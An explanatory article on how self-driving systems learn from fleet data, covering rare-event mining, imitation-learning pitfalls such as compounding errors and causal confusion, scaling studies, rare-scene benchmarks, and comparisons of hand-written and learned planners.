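Tesla therefore has an advantage over Waymo in the number of rare events it meets. The advantage is smaller for events that happen only in cities, since more than half of Tesla's supervised miles were elsewhere. It also shrinks for even rarer events, since 13 billion miles give only a 12% chance of meeting an event that occurs once per 100 billion miles, and there may be a great many kinds of event that rare. Electrek reports that Musk raised the mileage he considered sufficient from 6 billion to 10 billion, and argues that not all data is equally useful. Tesla has since passed 10 billion miles, and its customers still have to supervise the system.

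### Finding the useful seconds

Elluswamy says the fleet produces more video than Tesla could store, so software has to pick out the moments worth keeping. One way is an explicit trigger, a condition that an engineer writes, such as hard braking followed by a swerve. Another is a small network that detects one type of scene, such as a car on a trailer. A person still has to decide what to look for in both cases, but this is much easier than writing a driving rule. An engineer who sets a trigger for hard braking will collect recordings of horses, sofas and tsunamis without listing any of them.

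The software can also compare the network's predictions with what happened next. While a person drives, the network can predict the next few seconds without controlling the car, an arrangement often called shadow mode. If it predicts that the driver will continue at 15 metres per second and the driver stops for a worker holding a sign, the software flags the recording for examination, even though nobody told it to look for workers with signs. People still decide how large a difference has to be, and many large differences reflect only ordinary choices, such as stopping for petrol. The comparison also misses a danger that neither the driver nor the network detected, if nothing happened as a result.

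When the software is driving, an intervention by the driver serves the same purpose. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that interventions provide a training signal without anyone having to label each video frame. But a driver may take over because the car was about to hit something, was slow, or was heading somewhere the driver no longer wanted to go. Engineers have to separate these cases or write software that does. A driverless taxi has nobody to intervene, so the company needs other signals, such as hard braking or a request for remote help.

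False alarms make this search difficult. If a trigger responds to something harmless once per 1,000 miles, it will collect a million useless clips for each event that occurs once per billion miles. A stricter trigger collects fewer useless clips, but it may also miss the rare event.

Engineers can also search recordings they have already stored. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo did this to build a public set of rare driving scenes. They defined 11 categories and wrote search criteria for most of them, such as cyclists losing control nearby or uniformed people directing traffic. They also used Google's Gemini to search for unusual objects. In one test, they searched 6,391,012 miles of recordings and found 6,888 miles that met the criteria. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original distance.

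Most of Waymo's criteria used labels that its existing software had produced, including the positions and predicted movements of other road users. If that software had labelled a cyclist as a post, a search for cyclists losing control would probably miss the scene. The Gemini search may find some of these scenes, but a person still has to choose what to search for.

After collecting the clips, the company decides how often to show each type to the network during training. If rare scenes make up 0.03% of the recordings, showing each of them 100 times as often raises their share to about 3%. Showing them too often could teach the car to mistake shadows for debris. Elluswamy says Tesla reduces its data to an essential amount that covers the whole range of driving. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* quotes him as saying that the training data amounts to more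 than 1,000 lifetimes of driving, with corner cases extracted, but he did not publish the data behind the claim.

### Turning a recording into better driving

Imitation learning works when the recorded driver handled the situation well. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that people may respond inconsistently to unusual situations, which are the ones the company most wants to learn from. Of 30 recordings of the same rare event, ten might show a driver braking, ten swerving and ten crashing. Someone has to choose which recordings to copy, or write a rule or train a model to select them.

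Interventions are hard to use as training data because they show how a person recovered from the software's mistake, which may have happened several seconds earlier. If a car enters a junction too fast and the driver brakes hard, copying the braking teaches the network to brake late. The recording contains no example of approaching the junction more slowly, though reinforcement learning in simulation may find a slower approach if engineers write a suitable reward.

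Companies can also make simulated variants of a recording. Elluswamy described a scene in which another vehicle originally stayed in its lane. Tesla's engineers changed the scene so that the vehicle cut across the Tesla's path, while the rest of the traffic moved as before. Tesla generates such scenes with the image-generating network, or world model, that it also uses to rerun old failures. It can train this network on bad driving as well as good, because the network only has to learn what happens after an action.

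A company with 30 recordings of a rare event could simulate 1,000 variants of each and train on 30,000 examples, but it would still have only 30 independent records of how the event unfolds in reality. If none of them took place on ice, the simulated cars may grip icy roads better than real ones would. Engineers can also simulate events that the fleet has never encountered, but they then have to think of those events themselves, which fleet learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

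Elluswamy's best example of training carrying over to a new case is a video of a motorway drive in which a car ahead of a Tesla begins to spin. The Tesla brakes at about 4 m/s² before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. Elluswamy attributes this to a large amount of data on such cases. The video shows that the system can react before a collision makes the danger obvious, but not how closely the scene resembled one in the training data or how often the system fails in similar scenes.

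Tesla's engineers rerun a database of old failures before release. They also build a balanced set of test scenes, because a random sample of fleet video would mostly contain dull motorway driving. Elluswamy calls building this set extremely important but very tedious, and says evaluation is the hardest part of developing the system. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe another check, in which companies replay fleet recordings and rank the new software's paths for safety and comfort. Waymo (2026) says its software goes through a formal safety review before deployment.

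People choose the test scenes, the criteria for a good path and the score required for release. If an old problem is in both the training data and the test database, passing the test shows only that the network learned that case. To find out whether it can also handle similar cases, engineers need to test it on similar recordings that they kept out of training. Even a good result on those falls well short of statistical proof that the car is safe.

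### What happens as data and computing grow

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best public evidence that larger training runs improve driving. Researchers at Waymo trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on data from human safety drivers. The data covered 5.6 million miles and 447,000 hours, and yielded 541 million overlapping examples. Each network received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users. Its inputs were road lines, traffic lights and the positions of other road users, so the study did not test learning from camera images.

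For each of seven amounts of computing, *C*, the researchers looked for the best balance between network size and number of examples. The best number of weights grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to *C*^0.44. A company with ten times as much computing should therefore use about 4.3 times as many weights and 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, so they needed far more data for their size. The researchers suggest this may be partly because networks need many recordings to learn the less common kinds of driving.

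The prediction error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing reduced it by about the same percentage. A power law with an added constant, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞, fitted the results better. Here *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is the error that would remain however much computing the company used. Some of this remaining error may be unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what other drivers will do, but the researchers think it is more likely to come from their limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified inputs.

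The researchers then gave the networks a route and tested them in closed loop in 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the surrounding traffic followed recordings and some reacted to the car. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures decreased as training compute increased, again towards a constant. This result matters more than the fall in prediction error because several earlier studies had found that better open-loop scores did not lead to better closed-loop driving.

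The study doesn't separate the effect of data from that of computing and network size, since all three grew together. A careful car could also fail a scene just by being much slower than the human. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

The researchers also found that a network can learn from drivers outside the fleet. They trained some networks only on the movements of surrounding road users, then tested them on predicting the Waymo car's own path. Ten miles of observing others were about as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own recorded driving. This strengthens the case for fleet learning, because a car records many rare events that happen to other road users. However, Waymo's vehicles recorded all of the data, so the result may not apply to recordings from other kinds of car.

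In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested networks that drive from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They compared two kinds of planner. A point estimator produces one best guess. If half the drivers in the data passed a parked car on the left and half waited behind it, the guess may fall in between, which is worse than either. A diffusion planner starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into one plausible plan, so its plan can be either to pass or to wait.

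Both planners were trained on five sets of scenes, each about twice as large as the one before. With little data, the point estimator did slightly better. Beyond about 8,000 scenes its progress slowed, while the diffusion planner kept improving by about the same amount with each doubling. A network's design can therefore affect how much a company gains from collecting more data.

The diffusion planner also learned difficult skills as its training data grew. After the researchers added 8,000 scenes, its success rate rose from 55% to 73% on 220 test routes, and from 47% to 77% on routes where it had to give way. It learned to move over for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which the version trained on less data could not do.

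This supports the idea that learned planners can acquire uncommon skills from more examples. But the researchers generated each type of scene equally often, whereas a real fleet records thousands of ordinary lane changes for every ambulance. Engineers had also defined the scene types in advance, and the network copied the driving of a hand-written program with direct access to the simulator's information. The experiment tested training on well-balanced data, so it remains unclear whether a fleet can collect such data.

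### Waymo's test on rare scenes

The public dataset that Xu and colleagues built from Waymo's search contains 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each. They used 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. These scenes, which Xu and colleagues call long-tail, are much more common than a once-per-billion-mile event. Their 0.03% share is about one mile in 3,000, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles.

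The researchers needed a score that allowed for more than one good response. For each scene, human raters found the earliest moment the problem was visible. An existing model proposed up to 64 paths, software narrowed these down, usually to fewer than 12, and the raters chose three, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when a path had several faults.

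A planner earns a path's full score if its plan stays close enough to that path. At higher speeds, the plan must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside these limits, the score is multiplied by 0.1^(*r* − 1), where each error is divided by its limit and *r* is the larger result. If the raters gave a path 10 and the plan is 1.2 metres to one side of it after three seconds, *r* is 1.2 and the score at that point is 6.3. If the plan is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average of the two scores is about 8.2. The final score for a scene cannot fall below 4.

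Across 19 systems, the rater score was only weakly related to the usual measure, distance from the human driver's path. One system had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most. For rare scenes, then, a company can reduce the average distance from human driving without producing plans that people consider better.

In one comparison, training on the rare scenes raised the score of a simple Gemini-based model only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several plans for each scene raised it to 7.39. Among the outside systems with detailed published reports, Poutine scored highest at 7.99, while a much lighter network scored 7.54. Poutine's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with the rater score, the same measure used for the ranking, as its reward.

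The minimum score of 4 inflates these averages. A planner that turned right where every rated path turned left would still receive 4 points. One that scored 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and failed completely in the rest would average 8. The test is also open loop, so it doesn't measure how errors build up.

### Whether rare cases improve as fast as ordinary ones

Nobody has shown that performance in naturally rare cases improves as fast as in ordinary driving. Baniodeh and colleagues did not plot a separate curve for rare events, and Holtz and colleagues made all their types of scene equally common. The Waymo study found that rates of improvement differed between the car itself, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so one average may not apply to everything.

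Results on rare scenes can have very little effect on the average error. If these scenes make up 0.03% of the examples and the network's error on them is ten times its error on ordinary driving, they account for only about 0.3% of the average error. The network could stop improving on them, and the curve of average error would look almost the same.

Even if errors on rare and common events fall at the same rate, errors on rare events might remain much higher. Suppose the error for each kind of event falls with the fourth root of the number of examples, and the fleet has recorded a common event 10 million times and a rare one 1,000 times. The error for the rare event is then ten times as large. Doubling the fleet's mileage reduces both errors by 16%, so the ratio stays the same. The fleet would have to drive 10,000 times as far to handle the rare event as well as it now handles the common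 one.

This calculation assumes that the network learns each kind of event separately. If recordings of horses also teach it to stop for sofas, its handling of rare events can improve much faster than the number of recordings of those events would imply. Baniodeh and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Zheng and colleagues, in which a larger share of rare scenes in the training data brought significant gains, but that result doesn't show how well a network handles rare scenes it has no recordings of. A company could test the assumption by removing every recording of one kind of event, such as animals on the road, training on increasing amounts of the remaining data, and measuring how the car handles animals.

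## What imitation of human drivers can teach wrongly

Fleet learning relies on recordings that show what the car should do, and on training that generalizes to new situations. This can go wrong in at least three ways. The human driver may have done the wrong thing. The car may get into positions that never occur in the recordings. Or the network may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the driver's action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it.

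### Copying drivers who break the rules

Suppose that in 100 recordings of cars reaching a stop sign at an empty junction, 70 drivers roll over the line at 2 metres per second and 30 stop, as the law requires. If training minimises the squared difference from the recorded speed, the network's best answer is the average, 1.4 metres per second. If training minimises the absolute difference, the best answer is the median, 2 metres per second, and the 30 stops have no effect. A diffusion planner, which can reproduce the spread of human behaviour, would stop on about 30% of its visits. Each of these results is correct by the measure used in training, and a million more recordings in the same proportions would not change it.

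The recordings do not mark which drivers broke the law, so someone at the company has to mark them. Engineers can remove the rolling stops, show the network the full stops more often, or restrict what the planner may choose. Bansal and colleagues suggest such a restriction for ChauffeurNet, Waymo's 2018 learned planner. ChauffeurNet produces a probability for each possible next position, so software could pick only from positions that keep the car within the speed limit. Tesla's special training for stop signs suggests that Tesla had the same problem.

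Correcting a bad habit learned from human drivers requires someone to know that the habit is wrong. This is easy for stop signs, because the law is written down. It is harder to judge how much space to leave behind a motorcycle, or how long to wait when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb, because the habits of most drivers may be the only standard available.

Networks that learn by imitation can drive badly even when their teacher drives well. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate a computer program that always obeyed the traffic rules and did not crash, but the networks still drove badly in heavy traffic.

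### Why small errors compound

A good driver rarely gets into trouble, so good driving provides few examples of how to recover from it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the problems this lack of examples can cause.

A drive consists of *T* steps. At each step the network either does what the human would have done or makes a mistake. Let *e* be the average share of steps with a mistake in an open-loop test. Because the test resets the car after every step, the expected number of mistakes is *eT*. At ten decisions per second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps, so if *e* is 0.001, the network makes 0.6 mistakes per minute on average.

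When the network drives, its first mistake takes the car somewhere the human driver never went. Nobody measured the network's error rate there, so in the worst case every later step is also a mistake. In a drive of 600 steps, a first mistake at step 1 then leads to 600 wrong steps, and one at step 300 leads to 301.

The number of wrong steps can be higher, because *e* is only an average. A network with a 60% chance of a mistake at the first step and none at the others also averages 0.001 over 600 steps. If that first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.6 × 600 = 360. In general, the first step goes wrong with probability *eT* and results in *T* mistakes, which gives *eT*². Ross and Bagnell had derived this bound in an earlier paper. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the same pessimistic assumption gives about 149 wrong steps, still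 some 250 times the open-loop figure.

The bound is much lower for a network that has also learned what to do in the situations its own driving leads to. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most *ueT*, where *e* is the network's error rate in those situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the bound for a one-minute drive with an error rate of 0.001 is 0.6 expected mistakes, compared with 360 for plain imitation.

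Both figures are worst-case bounds, not predictions. The car would reach 360 only if it never recovered, but when it is ten centimetres off its line, its camera view is usually much like those in the recordings. For drives of more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, *eT*² is larger than the number of steps, so the bound no longer excludes any possible outcome.

The figure of 0.6 also depends on favourable conditions. If a wrong action cannot be undone, as when a car slides into a ditch, *u* can grow with the length of the drive, and the advantage over plain imitation may disappear. An error rate of 0.001 is also harder to achieve when the network must handle situations caused by its own mistakes. A network can have a very low error rate on recordings and still drive very badly.

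### Correction data

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a network on the expert's driving. Then they let the network drive and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the network on all the data, and repeat.

In a kart-racing video game, a network trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off a track floating in space. More laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and contained little about how to recover. With DAgger, which added about one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

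In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position the program had never been in. Networks trained on situations they had gotten into themselves learned to get free.

Like the extra kart laps, most of what a large fleet of human-driven cars records is competent people driving normally. Correction data would be more useful per mile but is harder to get on a road. In the game, a fall does no harm because the game puts the kart back on the track. A real car driven by a half-trained network would have to get into danger before anyone could show the network how to recover.

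A fleet of supervised cars can partly substitute for DAgger, because a human watches the software handle situations that its own driving leads to. But the human shows the right action only when taking over, whereas in DAgger an expert gives the right action for every step, including the steps where the trouble began.

### Synthesised mistakes

Bansal and colleagues at Waymo avoided the danger by editing recorded examples to create the mistakes. They displaced the car and turned it by up to 60 degrees. Some of the resulting paths ran off the road or through another vehicle. The researchers kept these paths because the real recordings contained no collisions, and a penalty for collisions would have had little effect on training without any collisions to penalize. They gave each edited example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve unnecessarily.

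They then built five versions of the network, adding one change at a time, and tested each in 20 simulated variations of a scene.

| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering after starting off-centre before a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| With displaced examples | Collides about half the time | Recovers in the half of the cases with lower speeds |
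| With added penalties for collisions and leaving the road | Collides about half the time | Recovers in the half of the cases with lower speeds, less reliable at higher ones |
| With less weight on copying the human | Collides about half the time | Always recovers |
| With the human's path ignored in a random half of the examples | Collides in 10% of cases | Always recovers |

Displaced examples and penalties were not enough to get the car past the parked vehicle. The car usually got past only when the researchers stopped training it to copy the human in half of the examples, so that only the penalties shaped its behaviour in those. The 10% is not a true failure rate, because in some variations the car approached too fast for any driver to pass safely.

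On 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, plain imitation had a smaller distance error than the final version, although the final version drove far better. A company choosing between the two by open-loop error would have picked plain imitation, which never recovered.

When the final version came up behind a much slower car, it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The version with less weight on imitation handled these cases better. Bansal and colleagues also saw the final version become too aggressive in rare situations, and they conceded that it could not yet fully compete with conventional planners.

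Synthesised mistakes are also limited to those their designers think of. Pushing a car half a metre sideways teaches it to return to its lane, but not what to do after it has entered a junction too early. The method was convenient for ChauffeurNet because its inputs were drawings of boxes and lanes, which a program can redraw more easily than it can edit camera images. Holtz and colleagues (2026) approximate the method's effect by randomly changing the recorded position and angle of all the cameras relative to the car during training.

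### When more information makes driving worse

A network can also learn to reproduce the recorded driving for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, taken from inside the car. One receives the full picture, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human's braking well. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for a pedestrian, but the other doesn't, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

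In the recordings, the brake light and the braking go together because the driver's foot causes both. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. Formally, training estimates the probability that the human brakes given that the light is on. Driving correctly requires the probability that the human would brake if someone switched the light on by hand, and switching it on would not raise that probability. De Haan and colleagues call this mistake causal misidentification, and others call it causal confusion.

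Suppose a driver presses or releases the brake six times in one minute. At ten steps per second, a network that repeats whatever the driver did a tenth of a second earlier is right in 594 of 600 steps, or 99%. Its six errors occur when the driver decides to brake or to stop braking. Training favours the brake indicator light because reading it is a much easier way to reach this low error than finding a pedestrian in an image. Extra information can therefore make the driving worse even though it makes the predictions better.

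Even without a dashboard camera, the car's recent path or speed reveals what the driver has just been doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this version the copycat problem and describes it as widespread in imitation from past observations.

De Haan and colleagues first tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one network the usual input and another the same input plus the expert's previous action. In the games, that action appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the number in its input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

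They found the same pattern in earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, who used the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* as a simulator. A network that received the car's past path predicted unseen demonstrations better than one without it, but it drove little more than half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, and nobody checked directly what the network had relied on, so causal confusion is a likely but unproven explanation.

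Bansal and colleagues had noticed the danger at stop signs when they designed ChauffeurNet. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop has already begun to slow down. A network that receives its past path as input can learn to stop only when it is already slowing, and then it never stops on its own. They hid the past path in half of the training examples so that the network had to rely on other inputs. They then ran 20 scenes with and without the stop sign and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the car behaved correctly in all of them. This is a good test because it changes only the supposed cause, but it can't reveal causes that no one thinks of removing.

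De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, let it act with different subsets, and kept the inputs that led to good scores. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, so they estimated the effect of each input instead of trying every combination. On the two control tasks, they needed only a few tens of trials to find the true causes.

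The procedure works best if each input stands for one separate thing, such as the ball in Pong, but the pixels in a street scene do not correspond to separate things in this way. A program that first sorts the image into separate factors may sort it imperfectly. The researchers left realistic driving to future work.

### How more recordings can strengthen a shortcut

In simulated city driving, Codevilla and colleagues found that their car would stop and then not start again, which they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car standing at a red light is nearly always still standing a moment later, so the network learned the shortcut of associating low speed with not pressing the accelerator.

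The network needed the speed reading to control acceleration and braking, so the researchers could not remove it. They trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visible clues such as a green light or an empty road. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though the car still sometimes failed to start.

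The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recorded driving. The share of drives that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions.

All of the recordings came from one small simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra hours added thousands of similar waits and few new kinds of event. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to a fleet that drives across whole continents, but it does show that the value of recordings depends on how many different situations they contain. If a fleet's extra miles mostly repeat ordinary traffic, they may confirm a shortcut more often than they contradict it.

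Networks trained on the same recordings can also learn different faults by chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. One tended to run into other vehicles, while the other had fewer collisions but often stopped when there was no danger.

### Planners that hardly needed their cameras

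Standard tests failed to reveal how little some planners used their camera images. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined results on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives often used to compare end-to-end systems. They built a small network that received no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and turning, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. Over three seconds, its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. VAD and UniAD, two well-known systems that also used six cameras, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they had the same information about the car's motion.

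The researchers then tampered with VAD's inputs.

| Change to the input | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that hit another road user or object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

When VAD was given blank images, it could not detect any objects, yet its planned path moved only slightly further from the human driver's. One reason is that 73.9% of the recordings show a car driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right.

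Li and colleagues treat the strong reaction to a false speed as a safety risk. That part of their case is weaker, since a car's position three seconds from now depends mostly on its current speed, and any good planner given a false speed will produce a wrong plan. The blank images are stronger evidence for their case, but the share of planned paths that hit something still rose by more than half, so the cameras were contributing something that the average distance did not show.

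Li and colleagues found clearer differences between the planners when they counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, VAD in 2.47% and UniAD in 1.59%. The tests were all open loop, so the results reflect nuScenes and its scoring as much as how any of these systems would drive.

### Whether current systems still take shortcuts

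These older experiments used small networks, many of which learned in simulators or games, and none of which drove a car that customers could buy. Companies no longer rely on plain imitation alone, and larger training runs reduced failures in Waymo's scaling study.

Research systems still learn shortcuts. Holtz and colleagues studied a planner that receives a map-like, top-down grid built from camera images. The planner drove better with a smaller, coarser grid, although a finer grid usually helps a network detect objects. With a grid of 10,000 cells, the car completed 36% of its simulated test routes. When the researchers removed the far left and right of the grid and merged the remaining cells into 375 larger ones, it completed 57%. The open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

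With the fine grid, the planner put great weight on scattered cells that were far away, hidden from view or irrelevant to the task. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks along the training routes. The long list of cells may also have been hard to search for other reasons. But when they hid the outer cells during the test from a planner trained on the full grid, its success rate rose from 36% to 41%, so it must have been using some of the information in those cells badly.

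Merging the cells a little further, to 240, cut the success rate to 41%, presumably because the planner lost details it needed.

There seem to be no published tests of this kind on the software Tesla or Waymo now uses. Larger and more varied fleet data should make many shortcuts less reliable during training, so a network would be less likely to learn them. But it would not remove a shortcut that works nearly everywhere people drive. For instance, if cars ahead almost always stop at red lights, a network could learn to stop for the car instead of the light, and the fault would show only when its own car reached the light first.

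### Reinforcement learning and what the reward leaves out

Closed-loop reinforcement learning can in principle address all three failures. A network that waits for a brake light will hit the pedestrian in simulation and lose points. A network that drifts has to deal with the results. A network that has learned to roll through stop signs can unlearn the habit if the reward penalizes it.

Early results from reinforcement learning were modest. Chen and colleagues report in their 2023 survey that it had taught a real car to follow a lane on an empty street, about three decades after imitation had done the same. They think the likely reason is that scores give too weak a signal to train the deep networks that interpret images.

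Researchers had more success when they combined methods. Some trained the image-processing part on labelled data, froze it, and used rewards to train only a small decision-making network. Others started with a network trained by imitation and refined it. The Roach project used reinforcement learning to train a driver that could read the simulator's exact information about the scene, then trained another network to imitate that driver.

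A more recent success is Poutine's score in Waymo's test on rare scenes, though that test was open loop.

Reinforcement learning also produces faulty driving wherever the reward is incomplete. Suppose a simple reward takes off 1 point for every second of travel and 100,000 for a collision, and that a full stop takes 3 seconds longer than rolling over the line. Rolling then scores higher than stopping if it adds fewer than 3 collisions per 100,000 junctions. In that case, a network trained perfectly on this reward will learn to roll, even if every human in the recordings stopped.

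An engineer can add a penalty for failing to stop, but then has to define stopping. A car that halts briefly 20 metres before the line meets some definitions, but may be no safer for it because the junction is not visible from there.

Li and colleagues measured a similar effect in UniAD, which has a final step that adjusts each planned path to avoid other road users. The step reduced the planned collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%. But it ignored the road's edges, and the share of paths that crossed them rose from 1.72% to 7.83%. The step was a hand-written optimisation, not reinforcement learning, but the cause was still an objective that left out something important.

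Adding the missing measure is not always enough. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, its planned paths crossed the edge of the road less often because they covered very little distance. A car rewarded only for staying on the road could therefore score very well by standing still.

In reinforcement learning, the simulated traffic matters as much as the reward. Bansal and colleagues expected that merging and other interactions between drivers would need reinforcement learning with realistic simulated humans. If the simulated drivers always brake when a car cuts in front of them, the network can gain time by cutting in without losing points, until it meets a driver who doesn't brake.

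## Hand-written and learned planners compared and combined

Engineers write their own judgement into a learned system when they clean its recordings, choose its reward or limit the car's options. So when a company says it has replaced its hand-written rules, it may mean that it removed all of them, removed them only from the choice of path, or kept them to check the paths a network proposes.

### Removing every rule

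Probably no company has removed every rule. Musk came close to claiming this for version 12 of Tesla's software, but Tesla still had to train its cars artificially to obey stop signs. Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who run Mobileye, use this example against Tesla. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), they argue that hand-written code moves out of the car and into the preparation of the data. Someone has to write a program that finds rolling stops and removes them from the recordings, and a bug in that program can teach every car to roll through stop signs. They add that such a bug may be harder to find than one in driving code, which engineers already have methods for checking. Mobileye sells a rival design and so has a reason to criticize Tesla, but the stop-sign example came from Musk.

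They also make a statistical case for keeping some structure. Bias is the error that remains because a design cannot represent everything that matters. For example, a planner that receives only a list of objects and speeds cannot learn about a taut dog leash. Variance is the error from learning the peculiarities of the recordings. Dividing the software into parts adds bias but reduces variance, so each part needs less data.

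Their best example is the tractor. A network that learns only from drivers' actions learns about tractors when one gets in the way, which seldom happens, but a network that must also report the vehicles it sees learns from every tractor parked beside the road. This is a good argument for readable outputs but not for hand-written driving rules, because a single network can also produce such outputs, as Tesla's does.

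In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz wrote that nobody had yet built a safe driverless car just by adding data. Tesla's driverless taxis have since weakened that point, although the fleets are small.

### The 2023 nuPlan result

Researchers can test whether rules should choose the path by having hand-written and learned planners drive the same scenes. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison in nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each closed-loop test lasts 15 seconds. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on progress, comfort, speed and how close the car comes to a collision. Causing a collision with another vehicle usually reduces the score to zero.

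The simplest hand-written planner in the test was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead. It sets the acceleration to *a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s\**/*s*)²), where *a* is the acceleration limit, *v* the speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead, *s\** the safety margin and δ an exponent that engineers choose. If *a* is 1 metre per second squared and δ is 4, a car at half its target speed with a gap of twice the margin accelerates at 0.69 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to the margin, the car slows slightly, at 0.06 metres per second squared. In traffic that reacted to the car, this formula scored 77, compared with 72 for the best learned planner.

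Dauner and colleagues then built a stronger hand-written planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It applies the formula at five target speeds along three lines, one at the lane's centre and one a metre to each side. It simulates these 15 options for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps their present speed and direction. It then picks the option with the highest score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that option would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

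The researchers also let a network adjust PDM-Closed's plan. When it changed only the part more than two seconds ahead, the closed-loop score stayed at 92, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds. When it also changed the first two seconds, the closed-loop score fell to 58, even though the open-loop score, which measures how closely the plan matches the human driver's, rose from 84 to 87.

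These results make PDM-Closed look better than it is. It received the exact position and speed of every object and a detailed map, which a real car may not have. Its formula for scoring options closely resembles the simulator's. The reacting traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model too, so the other cars were unusually passive. PDM-Closed also never changes lanes.

The hand-written planner PDM-Closed did much worse on rarer events. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), it had the best overall score of the planners tested, but that score was only 42. It got past a parked car in the easiest of ten overtaking scenarios, which had no oncoming traffic. It had difficulty overtaking partly because it can shift at most one metre sideways, and the parked car in the Autoware example required 1.6 metres. With jaywalkers it did worse than the plain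 formula, and in one scene it avoided a collision by swerving around pedestrians at high speed.

### Sixteen textbook planners with learned perception

A planner in a real car has to work with imperfect perception. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested hand-written planners under that condition, using UniAD, the end-to-end system from the nuScenes tests. Look kept all the perception weights unchanged and replaced only the planner. The new planners received UniAD's detected objects, its forecasts of their movement and its estimate of where the road was, but no detailed map.

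Look built sixteen planners by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the motion along it. One way to find a path is simply to follow the road. The other three search for a way around stationary obstacles:

- A\* searches a grid of half-metre squares.
- Hybrid A\* considers only paths that a car can steer.
- RRT\* grows a tree of random branches towards the goal.

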